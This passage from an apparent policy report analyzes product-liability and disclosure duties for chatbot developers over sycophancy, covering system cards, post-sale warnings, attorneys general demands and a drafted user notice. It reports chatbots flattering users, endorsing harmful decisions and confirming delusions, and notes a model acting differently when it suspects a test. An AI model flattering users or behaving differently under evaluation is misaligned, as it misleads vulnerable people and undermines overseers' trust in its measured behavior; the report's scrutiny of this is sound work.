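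Makers of generic drugs, by contrast, must copy the brand-name label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue them for omitting a warning that federal law barred them from adding. FDA (2013) proposed giving generic makers the same power to update labels that brand-name makers have, but later withdrew the proposal.

The most recent decision, *Monsanto v. Durnell*, favored the manufacturer. John Durnell of Missouri sued Monsanto for not warning that its weed killer Roundup could cause cancer. A jury sided with him, but the Supreme Court reversed on June 25, 2026. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" its own (Holland & Knight, 2026), and the Environmental Protection Agency had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. Seven justices held that Durnell's claim conflicted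 with the statute because it would have required that warning. Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissented.

The law firm Dechert says the ruling relies on an earlier decision about medical devices and could extend to nonprescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods, where federal statutes contain similar clauses. Congress has passed no such clause for prescription drugs, so *Levine* and *Albrecht* still govern them.

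None of these rulings gives a chatbot developer much of a defense against claims that its warning was inadequate. No federal agency approved the words "ChatGPT can make mistakes," and OpenAI can change them at any time, so it has even more control over its warning than Wyeth had. That could change if Congress created an official label for AI systems and protected it with a clause like the one at issue in *Durnell*. Users might then get a better warning but lose the right to argue in state court that it was still inadequate.

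### A drug-style entry for sycophancy

The entry below follows the FDA's scheme for describing a reaction. Any researcher with access to the model could fill in the blanks marked TESTER, but those marked DEVELOPER require the developer's own data.

> **WARNING: THIS CHATBOT MAY TAKE YOUR SIDE WHEN YOU ARE WRONG.** This warning covers [DEVELOPER: model and version] and was last revised on [DEVELOPER: date]. When you ask about your own conflicts, the chatbot tends to approve of what you did, even if most people would blame you. It found no fault with [TESTER: rate] of users whom independent readers had blamed, compared with [TESTER: rate] for human advisers in the same disputes. In real conversations about personal conflicts, it gave unwarranted approval in [DEVELOPER: rate]. This is more likely when you reveal which answer you want, when memory of past conversations is on [DEVELOPER: rates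 with memory on and off], or when the conversation is long [DEVELOPER: rate by length]. In experiments with similar chatbots, approval made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Some users have become delusional or died by suicide after long use [DEVELOPER: number of reports, number of users], but nobody knows how often a chatbot contributed. Describe the dispute without saying which person is you [TESTER: effect on rate], and ask someone who knows both sides before you act. If you are in danger or thinking of suicide, contact a crisis line or emergency services.

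Cheng and colleagues have already filled in the first TESTER blank for eleven models. Outsiders could also imitate long conversations or invent user profiles, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, but they can't see how long real conversations run, what the chatbot remembers about users, or the complaints users send to the developer. The precaution of describing a quarrel neutrally also needs testing, because it may help less than expected if the user's sympathies still show, and FDA wants drug makers to qualify advice whose value is uncertain.

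The entry is far too long for the bottom of a chat window. Drug labels put the essentials in a Highlights section and the detail further in. Similarly, the chat window could show the 23-word sentence about personal disputes proposed earlier, with a link to the full entry.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most serious difference is that nobody checks the developer's text before users see it. FDA reviewers can ask for the data behind a rate and reject the rate if it is misleading, and the agency can withdraw a drug if its maker fails to report adverse events. A developer could choose the test on which its model looks best and report that result. The disputed count in the teenage depression trial involved academic researchers with no product to sell, so such problems should be at least as common with companies.

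Models also change far more often than drugs. A rate measured in March may be wrong by May, and a developer may replace a version before anyone has finished testing it. A drug label must list reactions to closely related drugs in the same class, where these apply. FDA also allows warnings about serious reactions that are likely but that nobody has yet seen with the new drug, provided that the label acknowledges they have not been seen. A new model could likewise start with its predecessor's warning and a note that the developer has not yet measured the rate. The developer could remove the warning if later tests showed that the flaw was gone.

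A pill has a fixed dose, so researchers can check whether twice as much does twice the harm. For a chatbot, the dose might be hours of use, the length of one conversation or the amount of personal information in its memory, and these may have different effects. The finding that the heaviest ChatGPT users fared worst is a correlation, so it can't show that more use causes more harm. An experiment that assigned people to shorter or longer conversations would be more informative.

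FDA already applies some of these ideas to AI. Its January 2025 draft guidance for medical devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that labels explain in plain language what the AI does, what data it uses, how well it performed and what its known limitations are. It suggests a model card, a short structured summary of a model, as one way to present this, and includes an example. To handle frequent updates, separate guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer ask FDA to approve a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but should tell users about them as it does.

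These rules mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots, because software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may therefore get less information about its known flaws than a radiologist gets about software that analyzes scans.

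## Whether publishing a flaw in a system card warns the user

The model card that the FDA suggests for medical devices began as an idea for machine learning in general. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, nearly all at Google, proposed that developers attach a page or two to each trained model, explaining what it is for, how they tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. One of their sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and gave its error rates by age and gender. They intended the cards mainly for engineers, companies and policymakers, but also for the people a model affects, who might use its card to understand the model or to seek a remedy.

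System cards are longer than model cards and cover a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. AI companies now write them mostly for specialists. OpenAI presented its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) as an "end-to-end safety assessment," and Google DeepMind writes in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it hopes more detail will "empower developers" who build on the model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long.

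### What the cards report about sycophancy

The *GPT-4o System Card*, which OpenAI published in August 2024, eight months before the sycophantic update, discusses the related subject of emotional reliance. During early testing, OpenAI had seen people use language that might indicate they were forming connections with the model. It thought a model that completes tasks and remembers details about the user could lead to dependence, and it planned to study the question further. The card's passage on emotional reliance gives no rate for how often it occurs.

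OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores, where lower is better. OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and could draw a bad reply, then scored the replies. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in the fast GPT-5 than in GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less among paying users.

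These figures are good evidence that GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o did, but a user couldn't tell from them how often to distrust it. The section doesn't explain whether 0.145 is a share of replies or an average severity. A user also can't calculate the new rate from a 69% fall without knowing the old one. If GPT-4o had been sycophantic in 10% of its replies, the new rate would be about 3%, and if 40%, about 12%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well on that measure. A user who relied on the card alone would hardly expect the 91% endorsement rate that Cheng and colleagues found for GPT-5.

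The sentence that introduces the scores lists them in reverse order, so it attributes GPT-4o's score to GPT-5. Only the table below it is correct, and even a careful reader could mix up the scores. ChatGPT's on-screen notice doesn't include any of this information.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception and mental health in the nine sections before its assessment of catastrophic risks. None of those sections' headings mentions sycophancy, though OpenAI may cover it under another heading, such as mental health. In an update six days later, OpenAI cautioned readers of the alignment results that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) has a safety overview and sections on training and internal use before its assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement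 risks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, reports that the new model is less sycophantic than earlier ones. Earlier Claude models ran about 4,100 simulated investigations, often playing the user, and one of them graded the transcripts on several dozen qualities. These included sycophancy, defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition," and, separately, encouraging a user's delusions. The scores appear only in a chart, and Anthropic says they are mainly useful for comparing models because they depend on the scenarios it chose. It also acknowledges limited coverage of very long conversations, the kind in which some users are said to have become delusional.

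The next version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its card gives another reason to doubt scores from simulated conversations. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's tools flagged 43% of the audit's transcripts as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. If a model flatters people less when it suspects a test, its score will understate how much it flatters them in ordinary conversations.

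The most useful figures for a user come from outside the cards. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, an Anthropic study quoted by Willison (2026), used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people sought guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of those conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate, so 25% is not the share of users whom Claude wrongly told they were right. The figure is still close to what belongs in one of the blanks marked DEVELOPER in the drug-style entry for sycophancy, which shows that a developer can fill in that blank. A user with a relationship problem would not learn of it from Claude's on-screen notice.

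Google's cards are shorter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the company's model cards as a source of "essential information," including known limitations. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, counted the pages in Google's earlier card for a preview of Gemini 2.5. Of 17 pages, two covered safety evaluations, eight covered the most severe risks and half a page covered outside testing. Another company's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety evaluations.

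A broader audit, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 points to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some questions and added companies since the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A high score wouldn't show that a company had warned anyone, since the index gives credit for publishing information whether or not users see it.

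Developers have released some models without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google later published a card, which a governance expert called meager. Fortune also reported that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it considered the model "not a frontier model." That may be a sensible reason not to report on weapons risks, since helping with weapons requires a very capable model, but a much less capable model can still flatter people.

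### Whether a card reaches the person at risk

The case against treating a card as a warning to users has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A warning must reach the person at risk in a form that person can use.
2. Few users open a system card, and those who do will find little in it that they can use.
3. A card therefore informs experts and deployers but doesn't warn users.

The first premise follows from the tests for an adequate warning, such as Becker's requirement that the warning catch the attention of likely users. The main exception is a warning to an intermediary between the maker and the user, such as a doctor.

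The evidence for the second premise is indirect, but it is hard to see how it could be false. The card for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages and would take about seven hours to read at two minutes a page. Its four-page executive summary doesn't mention sycophancy. A user who reached the discussion of sycophancy, about halfway through, would learn that the model is less sycophantic than earlier ones, which sounds reassuring, and would find no suggested precautions.

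A system card sits on a separate website, and a person can use a chatbot for years without visiting it. A developer could object that the law doesn't require users to read a warning, and that a drug company, for example, doesn't have to prove that patients read the leaflet. But the leaflet comes with the drug. Publishing a flaw in a system card is more like a drug company describing a side effect in a medical journal and leaving it off the label.

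The length is also avoidable. OpenAI published a numbered summary of its safety findings for GPT-6 Astra in addition to the full card. The summary covers topics such as violent attack planning and fraud and refers readers to the card for more. OpenAI could do the same for sycophancy and link to the summary from the chat window.

### Whether journalists pass the information on

Most people never read system cards, but they can learn about some of the contents from the news, as they do with scientific papers. In August 2024, articles such as TechRadar's *OpenAI is worried that ChatGPT-4o users are developing feelings for the chatbot* and *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* described the GPT-4o card's passage on emotional reliance for general readers. The articles were clearer than the card, and a user would have learned more from the headlines alone than from the notice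 under the chat window.

Scrutiny of a system card may have led Anthropic to change a product. On June 9, 2026, the company disclosed in the card for Fable 5 that a new safeguard would limit the model's help with building advanced language models. Jonathon Ready noticed that Anthropic would not tell users when this happened, and Willison (2026) publicized the omission the next day. A changelog dated June 11 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records a revision to the safeguard. According to a copy of the changelog, Anthropic made such requests fall back to an Opus model instead. The changelog gives no reason for the revision, but the timing suggests that the criticism prompted it.

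That safeguard was new and affected the sort of people who read system cards. A flaw that persists from one version to the next is less likely to get attention. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the major cards at length, focuses on what has changed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explains that he tries to skip the many items that must be in a card "in case something goes wrong" but look just as one would expect. His review of the newest Claude card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists 37 headings, none of which mentions sycophancy. This is a reasonable choice, since he writes for people who want to know what is new, but a developer can't count on such reviewers to repeat an old warning to each new user.

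If nearly every user had learned from the news that chatbots take their side, the danger might count as obvious, and the developer would not have to warn about it. To make this argument, the developer would need evidence of what users know, which publishing a system card does not provide.

### Whether deployers resemble prescribing doctors

A system card is more useful to a deployer, such as a company that builds a coaching app on Claude, than to a user. The deployer has a reason to read it before choosing a model, and usually controls the screen where a warning would appear. The developer may have no direct contact with the app's users. This is the best argument for letting a developer warn someone other than the user.

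Developers already give deployers the kind of detail that users lack. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes several ways the model behaves differently from earlier ones and tells the businesses building on it to "start with the section that matches what you observe." One section, for example, covers how to make the model finish when a task ends before the work is done. This guidance has most of the features of a specific warning, so length and technical difficulty don't explain why someone chatting with Claude gets only a general disclaimer.

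The comparison with doctors fails for people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, because there is no intermediary to warn. It is also weak for many apps. A deployer rarely knows its users, and it may earn more if they keep chatting, which would give it a motive to leave the warning out.

In California, a supplier that sells to another business can leave it to that buyer to warn users if the buyer has an adequate warning or already knows the danger, and if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. Whether the reliance is reasonable depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to warn people, and whether the supplier could practically have warned them itself. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a worker who had handled asbestos pipe and later developed cancer sued a company that had supplied asbestos to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville.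 The supplier argued that Johns-Manville already knew the dangers of asbestos, but the state's Supreme Court held that this knowledge alone was not enough.

Under that rule, posting a system card and hoping that deployers read it would be a poor defense. A developer would do better to send deployers a short description of the flaw and a warning written for users, and to require by contract that they display the warning. The developer could then show that it had reasonably relied on the deployer. Such contracts exist, and Anthropic's usage policy, for example, sets requirements for businesses that use its models in high-risk settings.

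The deployer would still have to do some testing of its own. An expert criticizing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card told Fortune that models adapted for a special purpose can behave quite differently from the original. If the coaching company trains its model further to sound more encouraging, the developer's sycophancy score no longer applies to the product, and only the coaching company can measure the new rate.

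### Candor and proof of knowledge

A system card helps both sides in a lawsuit. OpenAI could show a jury that it measured sycophancy, trained GPT-5 to reduce it and published the results. In *Walters*, the judge accepted OpenAI's disclaimers as evidence that it had taken care, and a detailed card should be stronger evidence.

The same card makes it nearly impossible for OpenAI to deny that it knew GPT-4o was sycophantic. The card's baseline was the latest GPT-4o, not the version withdrawn in April 2025, so by OpenAI's own test the model users had after the rollback was still nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. A plaintiff could use those scores to show that OpenAI knew about the flaw and to argue that a safer design was possible. The scores would help less in a case like Adam Raine's, because he died four months before the card came out and the card doesn't show when OpenAI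 first had them.

The rules of evidence give developers only partial protection. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or needed a warning. The rule is meant to avoid punishing companies for fixing things. But courts mostly apply it to the improvement rather than to tests or reports about the problem, so a judge might exclude evidence of the switch to GPT-5 and still let the jury see the 0.145 figure. California's state courts, where most of the cases against OpenAI are, don't apply their version of the rule to strict liability claims.

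A developer that discloses a flaw only in its card has therefore proved that it knew about the danger, but it has not told the people in danger. It could fix this by warning users as well, or avoid it next time by publishing less. Ramakrishnan's worry that liability will discourage disclosure is reasonable, but so far there is little evidence either way. The average transparency score fell in 2025, when lawsuits over sycophancy had barely begun. OpenAI's GPT-5 card has a section on sycophancy, but the first nine sections of its GPT-6 Astra card have no such heading. The change might reflect legal caution or a belief that the problem had become less important. Anthropic published its 25% and 38% figures in a year when OpenAI faced dozens of suits over its chatbot.

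Omitting a flaw from a system card would also give a developer only limited protection. Plaintiffs can demand internal test results during a lawsuit, and jurors are unlikely to sympathize with a company that measured a danger and deleted the result from its card. The greater risk is that developers will stop running the tests. The rule on constructive knowledge, which treats a developer as knowing what it should have discovered, only partly prevents this. A legislature could give developers less choice about disclosure by requiring publication.

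### What the law requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases such a model, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, along with a general framework for managing such risks. Developers can publish the report as part of a system card.

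SB 53 does little about sycophancy because it defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sixty suicides after sixty separate conversations would not meet that definition, however clearly the model had contributed to them. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without measuring sycophancy, and the statute doesn't require developers to show their reports to users.

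The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Since August 2, 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to give "downstream providers" enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. That term usually covers the businesses this report has called deployers, which build apps on another company's model. The Act uses "deployer" for a person or organization that uses an AI system in its work. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the documentation requirement with fines in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

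In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to meet these duties. Its standard form separates the information for downstream providers from what authorities may request. Developers of the most capable models also send risk reports to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary if one is needed to manage the risks. Anthropic refers to both the code and California's law in its card for Fable 5.1.

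Sycophancy in personal advice is plausibly a "limitation" that a coaching app's maker needs to understand, so a European regulator could ask why a developer's documentation left it out. But that documentation goes to the app's maker, and the Act's general-purpose rules don't require the developer to tell the app's users or to put the information in the developer's own chat window.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come much closer to requiring a specific warning. The maker of such a system must supply instructions that describe its limits and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. These rules were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing,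 but not relationship advice, so the delay makes no difference to most users of a general-purpose chatbot.

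## Flaws discovered after release

A developer may find out how sycophantic an update is only after people have started taking its advice, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. A notice added then helps anyone who asks a new question, but people who already have their answers may never see it unless the developer contacts them. The obligation to contact them is known in American law as the post-sale duty to warn, and in December 2025 a coalition of attorneys general asked AI companies for something very similar.

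### The post-sale duty to warn

Under § 10 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for harm that a later warning would have prevented if a reasonable seller would have given one. A reasonable seller would do so if four conditions hold:

1. The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk to people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
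3. The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Most states now recognize some form of the duty. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a federal judge in New Hampshire had to predict whether New Hampshire would. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a race weekend. Textron, the manufacturer, had put its warning against riding there on the dashboard, where someone on the back wouldn't see it. In 2003, a lawyer for the family of a person killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back. A company lawyer asked for more details but apparently told nobody else at Textron.

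Judge Joseph DiClerico let Jenks's wife present evidence at trial that Textron had a duty to warn after the sale. There was evidence that Textron could easily identify whom to warn, since the dealer that owned the car used to ask Textron for replacement decals. Textron argued that people already knew the danger. DiClerico answered that the test is whether a reasonable seller would assume they knew, and that the dashboard warning suggested Textron had assumed they didn't. A developer that tells users its chatbot can make mistakes would likewise struggle to argue that users already knew about a less familiar flaw.

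Manufacturers fear this duty because it has no obvious end. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the Restatement's product rules, as calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty." The four conditions are meant to limit the duty, and a judge must find some evidence for each before a jury hears the claim. According to LexPlug's summary of the Iowa case *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, the jury must then weigh those specific factors, because a general instruction to decide what was reasonable isn't enough.

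### Applying the conditions to a chatbot

A chatbot developer keeps control of its product after release and supplies a new reply every time a user writes, so the ordinary duty to warn covers every conversation after the developer discovers the flaw. Section 10 matters for someone who received advice before the discovery and acts on it afterward.

Section 10 requires a risk to people or property, so evidence that a model encouraged users to stop taking medicine or confirmed their delusions might satisfy it, but evidence that it takes sides in family quarrels probably won't. The developer also can't avoid the duty by ignoring complaints. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* quotes a New Jersey decision, *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, under which a manufacturer may have to take reasonable steps to notify consumers because of what it later learned or should have learned. Section 10 and Ohio's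 statute differ if the developer knew of the flaw all along. Section 10 can apply even if the product was already defective when sold, while Ohio's statute, at issue in O'Connor's opinion in *Linert v. Foutz* (2016), covers risks that nobody discovered until after the sale. An Ohio plaintiff who can prove the developer knew earlier would instead rely on its failure to warn at the time of sale.

User accounts make it much easier to identify and reach people. A power-tool company seldom knows who bought its saws, and a carmaker has to find owners through registration records and mail them letters. At an assumed $1 a letter, notifying ten million owners would cost $10 million, not counting repairs. A chatbot developer can put a message in the same window where the user got the advice, at almost no cost per person. People also rarely pass on a chatbot account, whereas critics of the post-sale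 duty often point to products that change hands, according to Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016). Character.AI's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), though some people have several accounts. People who use a chatbot without logging in have no account, so the developer would need a public notice as well.

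A developer loses the cost advantage when it lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. It then no longer knows who is running a copy, which puts it in much the same position as the saw company.

Users of apps built on another company's model are also hard for the model's developer to reach. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that McMillan, which had made the motor inside a ventilator, had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a potential fire hazard. A developer could argue that its model, like the motor, is a component of another company's product. The comparison is weaker if the developer still runs the model on its own servers and can message the deployer within minutes. The deployer would be wise to pass any warning on, since Fox Rothschild advises businesses that they may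 be liable for a chatbot's output even if they didn't develop the chatbot.

### What the attorneys general demanded

On December 9, 2025, the Iowa Attorney General and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The signers came from both parties and included officials from the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). California and Texas did not sign. The nonbinding letter asked the companies to commit to 16 safeguards by January 16, 2026. The signers argued that companies must keep monitoring for harmful outputs after release and fix them, and that failing to add safeguards "may violate our respective laws." They cited no statute that specifically requires companies to notify past users.

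The letter demanded a clear warning about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs" that stays on the screen where the user types. This demand is weaker than it sounds because ChatGPT already shows a line about mistakes on that screen, and OpenAI could argue that adding the word "harmful" would be enough. The warning also wouldn't have to mention sycophancy, the letter's main subject.

The recall demand applies if a company "cannot stem" dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs. The letter's only template for a recall is a checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household goods. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can recall it by switching every user to another version, without their help. Finding a safe version to return to is harder. OpenAI's rollback in 2025 restored a model that its chief executive had also described as too sycophantic.

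The attorneys general also asked companies to log incidents and fixes publicly, publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and set response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs. A log would let outsiders see whether the same flaw keeps returning, but only if companies count incidents the same way each year. Georgetown Law (2025) calls for "clear and consistent criteria" and measures that track whether harm is declining. Developers could start with their own rules. For example, OpenAI's published instructions for its models include "don't be sycophantic," according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, so the company could log a serious breach of that rule as an incident.

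Publishing test results before each release would help less with flaws that the tests miss, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in April 2025. Publishing sycophancy results, as the attorneys general specifically asked, would fix that particular gap.

Their most unusual demand was that companies "promptly, clearly, and directly" notify users who were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. The letter defines delusional outputs as those that are false or likely to mislead, including humanlike outputs. Taken literally, this definition would require a notice when a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine, and perhaps when one told a lonely user it missed them. Most regular users could receive several notices a month and would soon stop reading them. The demand needs a threshold, such as the requirement in § 10 that the risk be substantial and justify the burden.

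### How the companies responded

As of early December 2026, no company is known to have published a reply to the 16 demands or promised exposure notices. Some may have replied privately, since the letter included requests for emailed answers and meetings.

The next public letter to one of the recipients was about sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI a week after the deadline. Sycophancy came up again in the June subpoena from 42 states, which, according to Harvey, also covered advertising, health data and the treatment of minors and seniors. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively," Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*.

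OpenAI has since described safeguards including age prediction, parental tools and directing people in difficulty to real-world help, in a statement quoted by Condon (2026) in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. After eight states sued in October, the company also mentioned break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These measures may prevent some harm, but none of them involves telling users that an earlier answer was unreliable.

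Voluntary measures can also disappear with the company that adopted them. Character.AI had restricted what minors could do before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The states object in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that the restrictions are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. A buyer might still inherit some responsibility for warnings. According to Wilson Elser, a federal judge in the litigation over General Motors's faulty ignition switches pointed to evidence that the new GM had "actual knowledge" of the defect when it bought the old company's assets. A company that bought Character.AI and its list of accounts would also be able to warn users.

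### Data breach notices and product recalls

Companies use data breach notices to tell people about something that has already happened to them. In California, a company must notify residents if an unauthorized person has acquired, or is reasonably believed to have acquired, their unencrypted personal information. Since January 2026, companies have generally had 30 days after discovering a breach to send the notice, which must cover what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing and what the recipient can do. If a breach affects more than 500 residents, the company must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general, who publishes it. California already has something like the public log that the attorneys general asked AI companies for.

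The format of a data breach notice would also suit an update that made a model sycophantic, since in both cases the exposure is over by the time the company writes to users. But a company can often tell whose records a hacker copied, while it may not know which users were affected by a flattering answer, since some may have ignored it. A thirty-day deadline for notice is also too long for someone who is about to act on bad advice.

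Product recalls address dangers in products people already own. American carmakers must notify owners of a safety defect and repair it for free. For most other products, the Restatement makes sellers liable for failing to recall only if the government ordered a recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. California goes further and lets jurors consider whether a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled the product. The European Union's product safety rules require companies to contact affected customers directly where they can. They also bar recall notices from playing down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary," a useful lesson for AI developers whether or not the rules cover chatbots.

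### An update that was sycophantic for four days

Suppose a developer releases an update on May 4 and withdraws it on May 7, after finding that it often approved of rash or harmful decisions. The developer's logs show which version answered each account, so the developer can list everyone who received the update without reading any conversations. The list would include people who received the update earlier in an A/B test and were exposed to it for more than four days.

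Everyone who used the flawed version should see a short message the next time they open the chatbot, giving the dates it was in use and a one-sentence description of the flaw. Deployers that used the version should get the same information, along with wording they can pass on to their users. A public post would reach people who had used the chatbot without logging in. If a parent's account is linked to a teenager's, the parent should be told the dates and the flaw but not what the teenager wrote.

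People who asked for personal, medical or financial advice need more than a one-sentence warning. The developer could find them with an automatic classifier that sorts conversations by subject, as Anthropic did in its study of personal guidance. It should notify all of them, because trying to notify only those who received sycophantic replies could produce many errors. Suppose that 20 million people had asked for advice and 10% of them received a harmful endorsement. If the developer used a detector that caught 80% of those cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would notify 1.6 million people correctly and 1.8 million by mistake. It would miss 400,000, who might take the silence as reassurance. To estimate how bad the update was, the developer should put a sample of the same questions to the corrected version and compare the answers.

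The notice could appear inside the conversation concerned:

> From May 4 to May 7, this chatbot agreed with people too readily. We withdrew that version on May 7. The advice you asked for during that time may have been sound, but the chatbot may also have approved of a decision it should have questioned. We recommend talking to someone you trust who knows the situation before you act on the advice. If you changed or stopped a medicine, we urge you to call your doctor or pharmacist today. If you are in danger or thinking of suicide, we urge you to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

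The developer should send this within days. The estimate of how often the update went wrong can follow later in the public log.

Such a notice could alarm or mislead people. In the example, 18 million of the 20 million recipients had received acceptable advice. A woman among them whom the chatbot had rightly encouraged to leave a violent partner could read the notice as a reason to go back. The notice therefore says that the advice may have been sound. For conversations that mention abuse, the developer should include a domestic violence hotline instead of the suggestion to consult someone who knows the situation. A user who believes that he is under surveillance might take a notice about his conversation as proof. For users who show signs of psychosis, it is safer to send the general message about the dates, with information about where to find help.

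The privacy objection is serious because the most useful notices depend on what people wrote. Developers already run classifiers over conversations, so sorting conversations by subject wouldn't be a new kind of intrusion, but it would create a list of people who had asked about their marriages or their health. In November 2026, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed Character.AI's plan to sell its users' data. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes Maryland's attorney general, who said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts." Maryland had also signed the letter demanding direct notice. A developer can notify users directly and still protect their privacy if software does the sorting, employees never see the list, and the developer deletes it once the notices are out. Emails should mention only the update, since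 a spouse may read them. Users who have deleted their conversations should get only the general message.

Users may still need a warning after the developer withdraws the update. A developer might argue that withdrawal makes notice unnecessary, and European data protection law has a similar exception for a company that has, since a breach, taken measures that make a high risk to people unlikely. Withdrawing the update protects people who ask new questions. But a man whom the chatbot told on May 5 to stop taking his medicine may still be off it on May 10, and the old reply is still in his chat history. If he continues that conversation, the corrected version will read the earlier advice and may build on it.

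Developers have less reason to notify users individually if the flaw was mild. If an update only made a model praise bad poems too warmly, a line in the release notes would be enough. Developers also don't have to contact former users each time a new model is less sycophantic than the last, since the law doesn't generally require manufacturers to tell past customers about every safety improvement. Individual notices make sense when a version was much worse than users had reason to expect and some of them may still be acting on its answers.

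## Duties not to mislead and warnings required by statute

Every American state bans deceptive business practices, and an attorney general can sue a chatbot developer under these laws without finding an injured user. A company can deceive people by leaving something out as well as by lying. Florida sued OpenAI under such a law in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October. Legislatures can also write a warning and require companies to display it, as California and New York have done for companion chatbots.

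### Deception by omission

Companies don't generally have to advertise their products' faults. But a company that makes a claim may have to disclose any facts needed to keep the claim from being misleading. A hotel that advertises rooms two minutes from the beach, for example, should mention if the beach is closed all summer.

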